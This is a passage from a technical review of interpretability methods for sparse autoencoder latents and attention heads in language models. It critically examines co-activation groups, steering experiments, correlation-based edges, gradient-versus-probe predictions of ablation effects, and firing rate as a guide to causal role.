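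An attribution graph for the Jordan question would normally leave out this suppression because it includes only active latents. To find the missing latents, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looked for latents that were active on either prompt. The "can't answer" latents were active for Batkin but inactive or weaker for Jordan. A researcher can add them to the Jordan graph and trace their inputs because an inactive latent still has a pre-activation. The graph showed negative edges to these latents from the latents for known people and answers.

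Interventions supported this explanation. Activating the known-answer latents on the Batkin question suppressed the "can't answer" latents and made the model name an apparently random sport. But the interventions had to be much stronger than the latents' usual activations, and activating the unknown-name latents on the Jordan question did not make the model refuse. These connections are therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

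Comparing prompts works well when a researcher already suspects what is being suppressed and can write a prompt that removes the suspected cause. Without such a guess, the researcher may have to consider tens of millions of silent latents. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for latents that would fire after a single ablation, but have not tested this.

Turner and colleagues use a similar idea to score connections. They subtract the source's contribution from the target's pre-activation, apply the threshold again, and compare the result with the original activation:

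effect = aₜ − JumpReLU(hₜ − aₛV)

Here hₜ is the target's original pre-activation. This calculation can distinguish suppression from a negative weight that has no effect. In each row below, the target has a threshold of 3, and each suppressing latent contributes −6:

| Case | Other inputs | Pre-activation | After removing one suppressor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suppressor | 5 | −1 | 5 | −5 |
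| Target silent anyway | 0.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two suppressors | 5 | −7 | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, the target would be silent even without the negative input, so the connection has no effect on this token. In the third row, the suppression is real, but the score doesn't detect it because either suppressor alone is enough to keep the target silent, like the inputs of an OR gate.

In their one-layer model, Turner and colleagues used these scores to explain a latent that fires on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but other inputs that arrived through attention roughly cancelled these out. The weight from the line-break token was positive but small. Attention also brought in a signal that the surrounding text was code, and this signal was about as strong on spaces and other whitespace as on line breaks.

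The most effective weights included strong negative ones from the other whitespace tokens. These made the latent much less likely to fire on those tokens, so it fired mainly on line breaks. A score that counts only tokens on which the latent is active would miss the cases where this suppression stops the latent from firing.

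## What ablation shows about latents chosen by their activations

Latents that fire together can affect the model's output without influencing each other. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped latents by their activations on a single prompt. Ablating one group and amplifying another made a model answer questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. This is good evidence that the groups affect the output, but it doesn't show whether one latent in a group influences another.

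### Groups of latents from one prompt

Deng and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and public dictionaries of 16,384 latents for the residual stream at each layer. A typical prompt states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". They build the groups in four steps:

1. At each layer, keep every latent that is among the five most active on at least one token of the prompt.
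2. Draw an edge from a latent to one in the next layer if their activations correlate above 0.9 over the prompt's tokens.
3. Drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, along with any latent that has no edge left.
4. Treat each connected part of the remaining graph as a group.

They then set all the latents in one group to zero and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Typically, two or three groups had much larger effects than the others. On the China prompt, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% before ablation. When they ablated the group for China, the top answers became Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). When they ablated the group for capital cities, the top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%. The first group seems to determine which country the answer concerns, and the second seems to determine that the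 answer should be a capital.

For these interventions, Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the decoder's output, which leaves out the error term. Some of the change could therefore come from losing the error term rather than the latents. But losing the error term is unlikely to explain why the model's output changed from "Beijing" to other capitals in one case and to "the" in the other.

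### Steering with the groups

In the steering experiments, Deng and colleagues ablated the group of latents for something in the prompt and amplified a group for something else. They counted a trial as a success when the answer fit the amplified group. They found the groups using prompts with worked examples but tested them on direct questions without examples, so the groups had to work in a new context.

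The model had to combine a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city of". The questions covered 10 countries with three relations, 11 English words to translate into three languages, and eight verbs with five relations, such as past tense or synonym. Without intervention, the model answered every question correctly.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
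|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |
| Country facts, best single latent | 83% | 83% | 75% |

A few tests on country facts can succeed even if the model's answer doesn't change. France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and Nigeria, the UK and the US share English, so 12 of the 270 possible changes of country leave the correct answer the same. These are too few to affect the success rate much.

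For verbs, the success rate averaged 23% but varied widely by relation. Changing the relation to "first letter" worked 81% of the time and changing it to "capitalize" 31%, but changing it to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle the last three relations.

The country results replicated in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. When Deng and colleagues applied their method to transcoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, steering on the translation task succeeded only about 27% of the time.

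### How the groups were chosen

The researchers used co-activation to find candidate groups, then chose among them by hand. They first read automatically generated descriptions of the latents, but these were often misleading. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some latents for translation languages had descriptions about programming.

For country facts, they instead ablated the candidates and kept those that changed the answer in the most fitting way. This didn't work for the other two tasks, so they merged several groups that had large effects and seemed relevant. For verbs, they also chose separately for each prompt because this gave the best steering.

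The success rates therefore describe groups that people selected partly by intervention. They don't measure how well a group taken straight from the graph would do. Deng and colleagues say the selection was fairly simple and propose automating it by taking the groups with the largest effects and keeping what they share across prompts.

Groups did 10 to 15 percentage points better than single latents, which suggests that groups help, but ablating a group is also a larger intervention because it involves more latents, usually in several layers. A fair comparison would use another set of the same number of latents. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that steering with several latents for the Eiffel Tower was only marginally better than steering with one well-chosen latent, so the advantage of groups may depend on the concept and the method.

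Deng and colleagues also checked whether ablating a group damages unrelated answers. The table gives the model's accuracy, which is 100% without ablation. When the ablated groups and the questions belong to the same task, the table leaves out questions that overlap with the ablated concept and relation.

| Groups ablated | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
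| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country groups are quite specific, but the verb groups are not, since ablating them makes the model answer more than a quarter of the country questions incorrectly. Their poor steering results may have the same cause, but we would have to test other sets of that size to know how much damage any such set would do.

### A correlation of exactly 1

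The requirement of a correlation above 0.9 is easy to meet on a short prompt. Suppose latent i has activation u on one token and zero on the other T − 1 tokens. Its average activation is u/T, so its activation is u(1 − 1/T) above average on that token and u/T below average on every other one. If latent j fires only on the same token, with activation v, its deviations are v/u times those of latent i on every token, so the correlation is exactly 1 whatever the values of u and v.

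The China prompt has roughly 30 tokens, one of which is "China". A latent for Chinese topics and a next-layer latent for words starting with "Ch" could both fire only on that token. Their correlation across the prompt would then be 1 even if neither affected the other.

All the latents that fire only on "China" will form one group, provided they appear in consecutive layers. We could find the same group without calculating correlations by listing the sparse latents that fire only on "China". Latents for "capital" fire on four tokens, but two that respond about equally each time will also have a correlation close to 1.

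The cutoff can also remove a useful edge. Suppose latent i has an activation of 10 on "China", and latent j has activations of 10 on "China" and 5 on the last token. Over 30 tokens, their correlation is 0.89, so they get no edge, even if i drives j on "China".

The graph is also poorly suited to showing how information about the country reaches the answer. The model produces the answer at the last token, so attention has to carry that information there from the "China" token. A latent that fires only on "China" and one that fires only on the last token have a correlation of −1/29, or about −0.03, so the graph has no edge between them even if the first strongly affects the second through attention.

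### How to test an edge

When Deng and colleagues ablate a whole group, very different arrangements of latents can give the same result. Suppose latent i is in one layer and latent j is in the next, and together they are responsible for 6 points of the answer's score:

| Arrangement | Change in score without i | Change in score without j | Change in score without both | Latent j after ablating i |
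|---|---|---|---|---|
| i drives j, and j adds 6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | Stops firing |
| i and j each add 3 separately | −3 | −3 | −6 | Unchanged |
| A later AND gate needs both | −6 | −6 | −6 | Unchanged |

Ablating both latents together can't distinguish any of these arrangements. Ablating them one at a time identifies the second but can't separate the first from the third. Deng and colleagues did ablate single latents to see which layers mattered most, but they measured only the change in the output. To find out whether i drives j, a researcher has to ablate i and measure j.

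This experiment would take little compute. A researcher would run the China prompt, set latent i to zero on the token "China", keep the error term, and record the fraction of latent j's activation that disappears. The same measurement on pairs without an edge would provide a baseline. The best comparison pairs would be just as active on "China" but fall below the cutoff because one latent also fires elsewhere. If pairs with edges lose no more activation than these, an edge gives no information about influence beyond the fact that both latents are active on the same token.

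Balcells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on adjacent layers of GPT-2 small and found that the average effect of ablation rose with correlation. But they calculated correlations over 10 million tokens, and two latents need far more in common to reach a correlation of 0.9 over that many tokens than over 30 tokens. Even a large effect may only mean that both latents respond to the same vector, which persists across layers.

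A second test would check whether the edges help to find groups of latents that affect the output. A researcher would compare groups chosen using the edges with groups chosen without them, keeping the number of latents in each layer the same and their activations on the same tokens similar. If both kinds of group steer the model equally well, the graph adds nothing useful beyond which latents are active.

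Clarke and colleagues cite a related 2024 project in which Parsons and colleagues asked whether steering with two latents whose attribution scores correlate acts differently from steering with random pairs. Attribution scores estimate effects on the output, so this is a different kind of co-occurrence from firing together. Even if the correlated pairs had a larger interaction effect than random pairs, that would not show that either latent affects the other.

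### Matched controls for attention heads

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, compares co-active groups of attention heads, rather than latents, with random groups of the same size. Xu counts a head as active on an example when its largest attention weight is above that head's median, so every head is active on half the examples. Xu then estimates couplings between heads with an Ising model, adapted from the one Bhalla and colleagues used for latents, and uses clustering to form groups from these couplings. Xu also uses labels for the heads' known functions to choose which group to test, so the choice does not rely on co-activation alone.

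Xu ablates the chosen group of heads and five random sets. A group passes if ablating it worsens the model's predictions clearly more than ablating the random sets does. In two ordinary models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, the groups passed on both artificial sequences and natural text.

The evidence behind one of these passes is weak. In OLMo 1B, Xu tested a group of five first-layer heads on artificial sequences, where the model had to continue a repeated pattern. Ablating the group raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from the same layer, a difference of 1.8 standard deviations. But before ablation, the model got only 1% of the examples right and its loss was 9.5. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model had little ability for the ablation to damage.

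The comparison also uses only five random sets, so even if the chosen group were no different from them, it would have the largest effect of the six one time in six. The standard deviation is unreliable because it comes from those five values. On natural text in Pythia 1B, the group's effect on loss was 1.95 standard deviations from that of the random sets, but its effect on the score of the correct token was 52.5 standard deviations away. Xu suggests that later parts of the model compensate for some of the damage, which would keep the loss low.

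The third model, OLMoE-1B-7B, gave the opposite result. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs and sends each token to a few of them. After finding no usable signal in the model as a whole, Xu grouped the examples by the MLPs they used and looked for co-active heads within each group. The resulting clusters matched the heads' known functions about 3 standard deviations better than clusters from random divisions of the examples did. But ablating the chosen heads improved the model's predictions, especially on examples outside the group where Xu had found them.

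The heads in OLMoE were active together more than chance would explain, but removing them did no harm. Xu suggests that the heads in such a group may share an upstream cause while adding little to the output, or may all add a similar signal that the rest of the network cancels. Latents could behave in the same ways, so a co-active group of latents needs the same kind of comparison.

### Predicting an intervention from activation data

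Deng and colleagues chose latents partly by their effects, but many researchers choose them entirely from activation data. For example, they may look for latents whose activations correlate with the model giving a certain answer, then ablate those latents to suppress that answer. Guo and colleagues show why this approach can fail, even with perfect measurements.

Take again two latents whose activations are equal on every observed prompt, and suppose the output score there equals a₁. For any number c, the formula

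a₁ + c(a₁ − a₂)

gives the same scores, because a₁ − a₂ is always zero. If we raise a₁ by 1 and leave a₂ alone, the score changes by 1 + c, which could be 5, 0 or −5.

The same argument holds in higher dimensions. If an intervention moves the activation along a direction in which the observed activations never vary, we can add a term to the output function that depends only on the component in that direction. The function still fits every observation, but the predicted effect of the intervention can have any size and either sign. Correlations, rank tests, differences between averages and linear probe coefficients computed from these observations therefore can't determine the effect.

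Guo and colleagues compare prompts with the same task, answer and length, which leaves at most 11 prompts in each set. The activations of 11 prompts can differ in at most 10 independent directions, out of the thousands available. In the median case, nearly all of the change that steering makes lies outside those directions. This argument is weaker for a large corpus, which would cover many more directions. It also applies only to activation data used without the model, since a researcher who has the model can calculate the gradient and get the missing information directly.

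Activation data can mislead even when the observations cover the right direction. Guo and colleagues compare the gradient with a linear probe, which here is a regression of the output on a latent's score at the last token. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average size of the intervention gives a predicted effect. They show that the difference between the two predictions has exactly three parts, and illustrate each with a small example:

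- **The output may curve.** If it is x³ and the observed values of x are −1 and 1, the regression slope is 1, but the gradient at both points is 3.
- **Other variables may move with the latent.** If two variables are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing the first does nothing.
- **The size of the intervention may vary with the model's sensitivity.** If the output is x²/4 and x is 0 or 2 equally often, the probe predicts that setting x to zero will lower the output by 0.5 on average, while the gradient predicts 1.

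The probe is sometimes more accurate than the gradient. In the last example, the output is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 2, so setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average. The probe is correct in this case, and the gradient is wrong because it approximates the curve with a straight line.

### Gradients and probes in four models

The gradient did much better in real models. Guo and colleagues tested one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They chose latents with FDFI, which scores each latent's importance for predicting the output while allowing for dependence between latents.

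One example uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The 23rd latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer, which could not be inferred from its rank. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

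The broader test covers the ablations that changed the output at all, and asks how often each method predicted the direction of the change:

| Model | Gradient correct | Probe correct | Effect the probe could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probe did worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The last column shows how often the probe predicted almost no effect where the gradient predicted a noticeable one. Most of these latents never fire on the last token, which is the only one the probe reads. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since such cases were rare in Llama and the probe was still usually wrong there. However, the Llama figures come from only 23 latent–task pairs.

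Probes that average over all positions avoid most of this blind spot, but they still overestimate the effects. For the latents that FDFI selected, the steering effect estimated from the gradient was typically 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient.

The choice of method also affected which latents looked best for steering. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues steered each latent by its highest observed activation and checked whether each method's top-ranked latent had the largest actual effect. It did 16 times for the gradient, three times for FDFI and once for the probe. When they steered by five times that amount, the gradient's estimates were also far off for most latents.

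All of these results concern effects on the model's output. Guo and colleagues did not measure whether one latent changes another, so the figure of 91–97% does not measure how well gradients predict the edges of a circuit.

### Firing rate and causal role

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested whether latents that fire often are more likely to matter than those that rarely fire, using 20 sparse autoencoders of four types. They gave each latent an attribution score, the average size of its activation times the gradient, and counted the latent as causal if its score passed a threshold.

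Across all 20 dictionaries, the rank correlation between how often a latent fires and whether it is causal was 0.24, below the target of 0.70 that Sarkar and Deka had set in advance. The correlation was negative in three of the four dictionary types, ranging from −0.70 to −0.10, so latents that fired less often in those types were more likely to be causal. In TopK dictionaries, it was 0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this exception to the TopK rule, which ties firing to large activations.

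Increasing the dictionary size for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from 16,384 latents to about a million gave 15.6 times as many latents that fired regularly, but only 4.35 times as many causal ones. Many latents in a large dictionary may therefore appear in a co-occurrence graph while having little individual effect on the output.

This evidence depends on how well the attribution score measures causal effects. Its rankings correlated strongly with those from exact patching (0.84) but only weakly with those from setting latents to zero (0.36). A latent can also pass the threshold without being meaningful. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained encoder with a random one, nearly every latent fired, and about nine times as many passed the threshold. Latents can affect the output simply because they add vectors that later layers use, whether or not they represent anything.

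### When observation predicts behavior

Activation data can still be useful for choosing latents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which describes a method for finding latents to steer with, reports that latents chosen only for their interpretability were "surprisingly causal" of their labels. Deng and colleagues also found that a latent that fires only on "China" was a good candidate for changing answers about China.

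In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) question whether intervention is the only sound basis for explaining a model's behavior. They trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as balanced or not, using training data that fit more than one rule. A model could learn that every parenthesis must close in the right order, or only that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses must match. These rules give different results for a string such as ")(", so models that do equally well in training can behave differently on new strings. The researchers found that observational tools, applied to the models' attention patterns, could predict this behavior without any intervention.

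This result is compatible with the failures that Guo and colleagues describe, because the two groups are predicting different things. Kaufmann and colleagues predict how an unchanged model will respond to unfamiliar inputs. The attention pattern can help with this even if it doesn't cause the behavior, since training may have produced both. Guo and colleagues predict the effect of changing the model's activations, and a pattern that is only a by-product won't help them do that.

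Whether an attention pattern is a by-product can also change during training. Xu followed attention heads through saved versions of several models. In two of them, heads that would later attend to the first token affected the output about 2 billion training tokens before that attention pattern appeared. At one point in training, ablating heads that clearly attended to the previous token had no detectable effect.
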